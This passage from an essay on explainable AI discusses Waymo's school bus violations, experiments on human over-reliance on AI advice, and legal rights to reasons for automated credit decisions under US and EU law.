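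Supporters of relying on a track record can fairly say that Waymo's critics have found fault with a badly chosen measure, and that the remedy is a better one. Nobody needs insight into a model to think of school buses as a special case, because every American driving student learns about them. NHTSA seems to have reasoned similarly. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo that December, it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Anyone could calculate the violation rate from that figure and a full count of the violations, but neither is public.

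### Waymo's position and Koopman's criticism

Waymo's main defence is its overall record. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. Newer figures are similar, with seven such crashes where human drivers would be expected to have about 93. In January 2026, after about two dozen violations in Austin, Peña said he was confident that the cars were safer than human drivers around school buses in particular, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

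Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the opposite. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. Peña and Koopman could both be right if Peña means collisions and Koopman means violations. Both claims are hard to check without knowing the number of buses encountered. People also often pass stopped school buses, as five other vehicles did on 12 January, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a rate.

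Koopman's objection to the mileage argument doesn't depend on that estimate. Either the cars had always passed school buses and Waymo had missed it or failed to act, or an update had introduced the fault. If it was an update, he argues, different software drove the earlier miles, so they couldn't be used to predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo's recall report supports the update explanation, at least for the fault it describes. Koopman also asks what other dangers Waymo may have missed that will appear as it expands to more cities.

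A reader of Koopman's article replied that cars which are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations may still be worth having, if the net result is fewer deaths and injuries. This is a good reason not to ban the cars, but a weaker reason to reject the Austin schools' request that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses. Koopman says Waymo refused, and that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. Restricting the hours is like warning on a drug's label that certain patients should not take it. The company only has to know when the failures happen, and it can keep most of the benefit while engineers look for the cause.

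### Finding the fault and repairing it

People discovered the school bus problem by watching the cars. Waymo's monitoring picked up an early case, a bystander's video led the regulator to get involved, and cameras on buses showed how often it was happening. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see a violation. A city with neither cameras nor attentive bystanders might have reported no violations even if they were occurring.

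Waymo needed explanations once it had to repair the fault. A violation on video could mean that the car had failed to recognise the bus, had recognised the bus but not the stop arm, or had followed some other rule that overrode the duty to wait. Each cause needs a different repair. If engineers had guessed wrongly and trained the system on more pictures of school buses, the cars would probably have kept moving off to get out of the way. The engineers needed local explanations of what the software had calculated in particular encounters, and from these they worked out a general explanation of the fault.

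NHTSA also asked Waymo for a short account of the decision-making behind each possible violation. If the video did not make the car's behaviour clear, it wanted displays of what the system had perceived and planned. German investigators recovered this kind of evidence from the Tupolev's collision avoidance computer after the Überlingen collision. It is available only if a system produces intermediate results that people can read, such as the predicted path of a bus. Koopman suspects that rare situations with their own rules, like stopped school buses, are especially difficult for systems in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving commands. He does not claim that this caused Waymo's violations. The cause of a violation would also be harder to find in such a system.

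The passengers did not need any of this, because someone choosing between a Waymo taxi and one with a human driver can reasonably go by the injury rates, which remained good throughout. The staged argument would let the company rely on those rates alone too, but Waymo had to explain its system again after more than 100 million miles because an update had changed how the cars behaved.

Even a correct explanation covers only the fault that engineers have looked at. Waymo's account of the conflict between its two rules may well be accurate, but it would not have prevented the wrong answer from Michigan. Waymo had a similar problem on freeways in 2026. According to the recall report it filed with NHTSA (2026) that June, it restricted freeway driving after several incidents around construction zones until it could identify the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned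 to freeways from 25 June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, saying that three of them had driven into restricted construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo then filed a recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes and was still developing a remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes a second recall, over cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

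## Recruiters who relied on an accurate model

Waymo's cars can ask a person for help, and in Austin that person gave the wrong answer. Many organisations use a similar safeguard, in which an employee reviews a model's output and makes the final decision. The employee is supposed to catch the occasional errors of a model that is usually right. But someone who has seen hundreds of correct outputs has little reason to examine the next one closely. *Over-reliance* means following a model's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong.

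### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate.

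He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with a model, and told them how often it was right (about 75% of the time, about 85% or almost always). The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each one. The table shows the results for the other 32. It adjusts for differences between the recruiters and leaves out 19 who failed an attention check. The confidence score runs from 1 to 10 and gives more credit for right answers the recruiter was sure of.

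| Help | Correct decisions | Confidence score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% model | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% model | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Near-perfect model | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% model did slightly worse than those with the 75% model. The difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the difference in confidence scores was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The difference in time was much clearer, at about 11 seconds per application, although both groups clicked on about the same number of sections in each application.

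Recruiters with the 85% model spent about as long on each application as those with no model, so saying that the weaker model made people work harder is at least as accurate as the usual summary, that the better model made them lazy.

Besides over-relying on the models, recruiters also overruled them when they were right. Those with the near-perfect model followed it about 85% of the time, so nearly all their mistakes came from overruling a correct recommendation. Those with the 85% model scored lower than it would have alone, so they must have overruled more right answers than wrong ones. Experienced recruiters were more inclined to trust their own judgement, and they gained 10.9 percentage points from the near-perfect model, compared with 16.8 for the less experienced.

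Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The recruiters had also read that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates chosen by the better model but only "pleased" with those chosen by the weaker one, and this wording might have mattered more than the percentages. Collins is more confident about the difference in time. Buijsman describes another experiment, which suggests that stated accuracy has only a modest effect. People agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

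### Why people stop checking

Dell'Acqua also offers a simple mathematical account of why effort might fall. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and that the recruiter can either accept the model's recommendation or find the right answer through an effort that costs *C*. Then checking is worthwhile only if

chance that the model is wrong > *C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.2 and every recommendation is equally likely to be wrong. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from checking and 0.75 from accepting, so the recruiter checks and every decision is right. With an 85% model, accepting is better (0.85 against 0.8), so the recruiter stops checking and 15% of decisions are wrong. The recruiter gains from the better model, but the employer, who doesn't bear the effort of checking, loses.

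Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real recruiters can't find the right answer every time, but the inequality still shows why the problem gets worse as models improve. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, checking is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than 1,000 times the effort of checking to the person doing it.

An organisation can respond without explaining the model. One method is to make errors matter more to the reviewer. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* describes six experiments with more than 1,300 people, in which errors went unchecked mainly because nobody was accountable for finding them. Airports use another method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of some passengers' bags. This gives security staff something to find and shows managers how often they find it.

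### Errors after a run of right answers

The staged argument relies on a period of supervised use to reveal how a model fails. But a run of good results during that period may make the supervisors less alert. In an experiment that the psychologist Nicolas Spatola published in 2024, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. According to Buijsman, those who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its answers became less accurate. The more they had relied on it at first, the worse they did overall. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola writes that this earlier reliance made people less able to spot "even obvious errors".

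More recent experiments with chatbots have also found a lot of over-reliance. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that 1,372 people accepted faulty reasoning from an AI assistant 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* adds that people who generally trusted technology accepted more of the faulty suggestions, while those who enjoyed thinking hard rejected more. The researchers gave people wrong answers on purpose, so these percentages measure how people respond to errors, not how often a good assistant would make them.

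Expertise protects people only partly. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the category was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80% to 45%. A 2023 experiment tested 758 management consultants with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model. On a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those of colleagues without it. Buijsman notes that a short training session made this worse, with a decline of 29% for consultants who had received it and 16% for those who hadn't.

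### Experiments in which explanations did not help

Explanations might help reviewers notice when a model's reasons are bad, but few researchers have checked. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 that tested an explanation method on people. They looked for tests only in the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases, such as "user interview", so they probably missed some. Even if they missed nine out of ten, the true share would be only about 7%.

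Many of the early tests were also hard to interpret because, when a model is more accurate than the people using it, even a meaningless explanation can improve their decisions by persuading them to follow it. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, knew of no experiment in which explanations had significantly raised people's accuracy, except possibly by persuading them to follow a more accurate model. A better test is whether explanations help people reject the model's wrong answers while still accepting its right ones.

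Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran such tests with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw exactly how the model calculated a price from two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the price. Participants who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its outputs. But when a model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were less likely to correct the mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These explanations were completely accurate, so post hoc methods that misdescribe a model can't account for this result.

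In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations on 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI models that assisted them were deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

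| Help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased models by about two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. They sometimes highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as bone, but most clinicians did not take this as a reason to disregard the model.

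Buijsman thinks results like these are weak evidence about the value of understanding a model. In several experiments, people who had seen explanations were no better at predicting the model's outputs, so the explanations evidently hadn't made them understand it. This is a reasonable reply to many of the null results, but it doesn't fit the apartment experiments, where people did understand the simplest model better. Also, if researchers can dismiss every failure as a bad explanation, it is hard to test the claim that understanding helps.

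### Experiments in which explanations did help

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses mazes to test the hypothesis that people ignore explanations when reading them is as much work as doing the task. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

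In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The highlighted path made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes, where people could solve the maze themselves without much trouble. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance. The estimated effect was 1.74, apparently in log-odds, which would mean that the path divided a person's odds of accepting a wrong answer by about

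e^1.74 ≈ 5.7.

The 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 16, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Another 170 people saw the same path written out as directions ("left, up, right, up…"). These were tedious to compare with the maze, and people who got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. In a fourth study, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. The larger payment reduced over-reliance, but the highlighted path reduced it more. These results fit the inequality above, because the payment made a right answer worth more and the highlighted path made checking easier.

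In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong answer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because software that can mark errors that reliably could reject wrong answers without involving a person.

de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, found similar benefits in two other tasks. They asked 264 people to find the shortest route through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Participants saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, part of one or none. Partial explanations, which left people some of the work, reduced over-reliance, but full explanations reduced it more.

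Making people think before they see an answer can help too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such methods with 199 people. The methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these methods also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

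### Checking the answer instead of the model

The explanations that helped all let people check the answer directly. If a path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, however the AI system found it. People can also check a proposed shortest route by adding up the distances, or a correction by looking up the grammar rule. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely improve decisions unless they let people verify the answer.

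A doctor who sees a heat map still has to work out what is wrong with the patient, which is as hard as it was without the map. A list of the features behind an apartment's price has the same weakness, because knowing how much the model added for a third bathroom doesn't tell anyone what the apartment would sell for.

So reviewers need more than a model's track record to catch its errors during routine use. They need evidence about the case in front of them, but that evidence doesn't have to explain the model. For example, a chatbot that cites a document gives its user something to check, even if the document played no part in producing the answer.

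This remedy isn't available for every task. A recruiter can't quickly verify that a candidate would do well in a maths test, and a lender can't verify that a borrower will repay. Predictions about the future are especially hard to verify because the evidence that would settle them doesn't exist yet.

### Buijsman's other roles for opaque models

Final decisions can be much less accurate than the advice people get from a model. In one of Buijsman's examples, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a model that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. A hospital or employer that looked only at the model's accuracy would expect a large improvement that might not happen.

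Buijsman has no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that improves final decisions, but thinks this will be hard to achieve when a person's only job is to accept or reject the model's answer, and suggests giving models other jobs:

- A system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results, and can explain it without mentioning the model.
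- In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and a model examined the same mammograms independently. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman's case went forward for further assessment.
- A health insurer lets a model approve straightforward claims. An employee decides the rest without seeing any advice from the model, so a person can explain every rejection.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing tools for explaining only the option that the machine recommends. It proposes software that helps people weigh several hypotheses instead, which is similar to the sepsis example.

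The screening example works because the two readers don't influence each other. Suppose each finds 80% of cancers, and their misses are independent. Together they would miss only

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.

A second reader helps less when some cancers are hard for both readers to see, or when a radiologist sees the model's output first and is therefore more likely to repeat its misses. A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, together they flag almost 10%, and somebody has to examine all of them. In the Swedish study, which covered about 55,000 women, one radiologist with the model found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250.

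Moving the model to an earlier stage doesn't eliminate over-reliance. A doctor who orders only the tests the software suggests may be able to explain the diagnosis and still miss a disease the software didn't flag. Buijsman acknowledges that the sepsis example assumes doctors will remain good at choosing tests. The insurance example is safer because the model's mistakes mostly cost the insurer money, and the insurer regularly checks the claims the model approves.

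### Removing the reviewer

Collins instead concludes from the recruitment experiment that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them alert. Collins's reason is that the 85% accurate model alone would have got about 15 out of 100 applications wrong, while recruiters using it got about 26 wrong.

Other evidence supports Collins. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, people did better with a system than without one, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the system, but when the system was more accurate, people tended to make its results worse.

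This suggests a fairly simple test for keeping a reviewer, which is whether their changes improve the model's decisions on average. But a reviewer who often overrules correct outputs may still be worth keeping, because they may also catch the few errors that would do the most harm and know things that the model's inputs leave out. In the recruitment experiment, only mathematical ability counted and all errors were equally bad, whereas a real employer would probably care about much more.

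Without a reviewer, an organisation also needs another way to find out when a model gets worse. It could have people examine a random sample of cases before seeing the model's answers. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 cases would give 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1%. This is probably a better use of people's attention than glancing at every output, although it would still miss failures confined to a rare kind of case.

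The sample would not help a candidate who wants to know why the employer rejected them. Some laws also require human oversight of high-risk systems, so an employer may have to keep the reviewer. But the recruiters' results show that such a requirement may achieve little if nobody measures what the reviewers catch.

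## Credit decisions and the right to reasons

Better review can reduce the number of wrong decisions, but it doesn't tell people why an organisation decided against them. Suppose a lender uses an opaque model that is right about 98% of applicants, meaning that it approves those who would repay and refuses those who wouldn't. The lender turns down someone who needs a car loan to get to work. The record is less help to that person than the figure suggests. Here is an invented example with 10,000 applicants, 400 of whom would not repay:

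| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,500 | 100 |
| Refused | 100 | 300 |

The model is right about 9,800 people, but 100 of the 400 people it refuses would have repaid. The chance that a refusal is a mistake is therefore one in four, compared with one in fifty across all the model's decisions.

The lender would also struggle to establish the 98%, because it sees who repays only among the 9,600 people it approves. Of those, 9,500 repay, or 99.0%. If the model wrongly refused another 1,000 good customers, the repayment rate would still be 98.8%. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe the same gap in information in hiring, where employers mostly see the performance of people they hired. A lender could narrow this gap without explaining anything by lending to a random sample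 of the people its model would refuse, but it would have to make some loans it expects not to be repaid.

Even a perfectly measured error rate wouldn't help this applicant find a mistake in their own case. The lender's file may show an unpaid debt that belongs to somebody with the same name. Or the debt may be the applicant's, but the file leaves out the long hospital stay during which they missed the payments. The model could process either file as intended. Only the applicant can supply the missing fact, and they probably won't unless they learn that the debt counted against them.

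Some philosophers go further and argue that lenders would owe reasons even if giving them never improved a decision. These arguments are procedural in Buijsman's sense.

### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. An applicant who knows that a lender compares debts with income can pay off a credit card before applying. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is strong enough to support a right when people can't realistically avoid an institution and its decisions seriously affect their lives. Lenders often meet both conditions, because many people can't study or buy a home without credit.

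Vredenburgh also argues that evidence of a problem cannot replace an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, a young man with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same information would not have known that it was worth complaining about. Vredenburgh therefore wants organisations to say which factors they used and why those factors are relevant.

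This could be expensive. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would burden the organisation. Vredenburgh therefore proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free expert help in using it, as caseworkers have traditionally done for people claiming welfare.

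Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme shows how useful a high-level description can be. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the government divided each recipient's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six. The formula assigned them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing, so they appeared to owe money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could use this general explanation to show that their debt notices were wrong, without needing a local explanation of how the system had processed their own case.

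That formula was simple, and the description of it was correct. For an opaque model, Vredenburgh would let organisations use a simpler set of rules that approximates the model to explain its decisions. This is a post hoc explanation, so it may not match how the model actually decided. If the simpler rules agree with the lender's model 95% of the time, they disagree with it about 500 of the 10,000 applicants, which is more than twice the number the model gets wrong. Vredenburgh accepts that some opaque systems would have to be abandoned. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the right prohibits procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply.

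### Power that the public can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from the power that organisations gain by using such systems. In his view, they must use that power wisely, follow proper procedures, and have the right to exercise it. His *publicity requirement* is that people must be able to check the last two. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record of it. When one of them orders you to pick something up, you can't tell whether they are a constable or an impostor, so Lazar doubts that the town has given the constables any authority.

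Unlike Vredenburgh, Lazar thinks organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. They do not have to explain every decision, as long as they can when asked, and explaining the system as a whole is often enough. A competent citizen should be able to find out which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar people alike, and who is responsible for it. Lazar also wants to know whether a slightly different input, or an equally good model that the developers happened not to choose, would have reversed the decision.

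London argues that patients would rather have an accurate diagnosis than an explained one. Lazar replies that medicine has three features that make opacity tolerable: researchers can test the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Lenders and applicants mostly don't want the same thing. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a job they can't reach without a car. Lenders can also only partly test their results, because they don't see whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

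Lazar's argument fits a welfare agency better than a bank. He concedes that a company with ordinary market power doesn't act in the public's name, and that the full procedural standards may not apply to it. Vredenburgh's argument applies equally to a bank, because it depends on how much people need credit and not on who provides it.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that a refused applicant should get reasons but thinks it is a mistake to demand explainable AI. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it can do, not on who or what made it. People don't expect children to explain everything they do, but they do expect a reason when one child hits another. Unlike a loan refusal, a bank model's decision to block a suspicious card payment needs no explanation, because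 the customer can simply confirm the purchase.

Robbins also explains why a track record can't replace a reason. In one example, the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. When a nurse asks why, someone answers that it must have been a good decision because the best surgeon made it. That answer gives the nurse no way to judge this particular decision, and a lender that quotes the model's 98% to a refused applicant is doing much the same.

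Robbins, however, argues that the explanation is mainly for the lender's staff, who need it to decide whether to accept or overrule the output. An applicant may learn that their debts are too high for their income without knowing whether the ratio justified a refusal. This is a fair point about expertise, but Robbins overlooks that the applicant is better placed to know whether the figures are correct.

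The "catch" in the title is that staff can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that if they know that, they could write the rules by hand and wouldn't need machine learning. He concludes that organisations should not use machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation. This goes too far, because a lender may know that income, debts and missed payments are legitimate considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. The lender can learn the weights from data while keeping the model readable, as Caruana and colleagues did for pneumonia.

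### Error rates, rationalisations and secrets

One reply is that lenders could publish their models' goals, error rates and biases. This would meet much of Lazar's demand, but not the needs of someone disputing a single decision. Buijsman discusses a proposal by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer that might help such a person a little. Applicants could suggest a different line between approval and refusal, and the lender's system would try to show that its own line is better overall. But if the model is opaque, nobody knows exactly where the existing line is.

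Another reply is that human lenders don't really know their own reasons. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterwards. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, makes the same point about credit, asking whether a loan officer could say how far her view of the economy had affected a refusal. Lazar answers that institutions can explain their decisions by showing what evidence they used and which rules they followed, without examining anyone's private thoughts. The comparison with people is a good argument against holding models to a higher standard than loan officers, but not for exempting them from the standard loan officers already have to meet.

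Doshi-Velez and colleagues also describe a human version of the staged argument. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. The second reason hardly applies to software, because a lender pays to build an explanation system once and each explanation after that costs very little. Also, even experienced doctors, who no longer have to explain themselves to a supervisor, still have to tell patients what is wrong with them.

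Explanations may also help people cheat. If a lender reveals that it counts recent credit applications, people may space theirs out without becoming any more likely to repay. But people who respond to an explanation by paying off debts do become safer borrowers. Vredenburgh therefore favours explaining what causes people to repay, instead of listing the signs a lender happens to use. Lazar would give sensitive details to public representatives in private, which keeps the details secret but leaves the applicant knowing no more than before.

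In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object that current methods often produce explanations people can't act on, so it makes little sense for the law to demand them. This objection applies most to post hoc explanations of very complex models, and less where a lender can read the reasons off a scorecard.

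### What American lenders must disclose

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer must notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

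*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a main factor, such as "age of automobile", even when its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

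Many lenders use a scorecard that awards points for each factor and approves anyone who reaches a pass mark. The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing reasons from such a score, along with any other that gives similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In either case, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 170:

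| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 62 | 2 | 75 | 15 |
| Debt compared with income | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 32 | 12 | 34 | 14 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 33 | 3 | 36 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 32 | −3 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 170 | 204 | | 230 | |

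If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "debt compared with income" and "length of credit history", while the second produces "debt compared with income" and "payment history". Both notices would be lawful, even though they give different reasons for the same refusal by the same readable model.

Neither notice tells the applicant how to get approved. Bringing their debt score up to the level of people who just passed would raise their total by 20 points to 190, and the lender would still refuse them. They would also need a longer credit history, which takes time. Such notices are more useful for finding mistakes. Someone who has never missed a payment and sees "payment history" on the list knows to check their payment record for errors.

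A lender with an opaque model has no column of points to compare. It can estimate each factor's contribution with a post hoc method such as SHAP, but the notice must list the factors the model actually used. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision still had to comply with the notice rules. In a second circular, from 2023, it warned lenders not to rely mechanically on the reasons printed on sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

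Lenders must still give the real reasons for refusing credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none concerns refusal notices. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still includes the warning that a lender may not tick the closest reason on a form if it isn't the real one. So although the CFPB has withdrawn its advice about AI, there is still no exception for lenders that use AI, even if their models have a good record.

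One of the July changes does weaken Krishnan's alternative to explanations, which is to check for discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Act, as the CFPB now interprets it, no longer covers *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than others. The agency looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Auditors can still compare outcomes, and some state laws still give the comparison weight, but the CFPB no longer accepts a gap between groups as proof of a violation. Refusal notices don't make up for this, because the factors they list rarely reveal what anyone intended.

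### A €10 phone contract in Austria

In the European Union, the right to reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses people's creditworthiness.

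A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked for an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide one. The company objected that this would expose its trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR by giving too little information, but the Vienna authority enforcing that ruling decided it had already disclosed enough. The customer challenged this decision, and another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" required.

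The judges held that the company must give the person a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't satisfy this duty. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. They linked the right to its purpose of letting people challenge the decision.

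For the applicant with 170 points, such an answer might be: "We would have approved you if your debts had been €4,000 lower and your credit history two years longer." This is more useful for planning than an American notice. A lender can also produce it for an opaque model by changing the inputs and running the model again. But many combinations of changes may lead to approval, and the lender chooses which to mention. The applicant also won't learn from such an answer that the lender's file contains somebody else's debt, unless it happens to mention that debt.

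The judges held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure resembles Lazar's proposal to explain sensitive systems to trusted representatives, except that the applicant may still receive part of the explanation.

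This right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender whose staff actually decide each case may fall outside the rule. New EU consumer credit rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, add a right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender's assessment involves automated processing.

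### One model under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Suppose a software company develops the model with the 98% record and sells it to a bank. These are their main duties:

| Stage | What the company or bank must do |
|---|---|
| Design and testing | The developer manages risks, checks the training data, and documents the model's general logic, design choices and test results. |
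| Sale | The developer gives the bank instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and, where applicable, features that help explain outputs. |
| Before first use | The bank assesses how the model could affect people's fundamental rights. |
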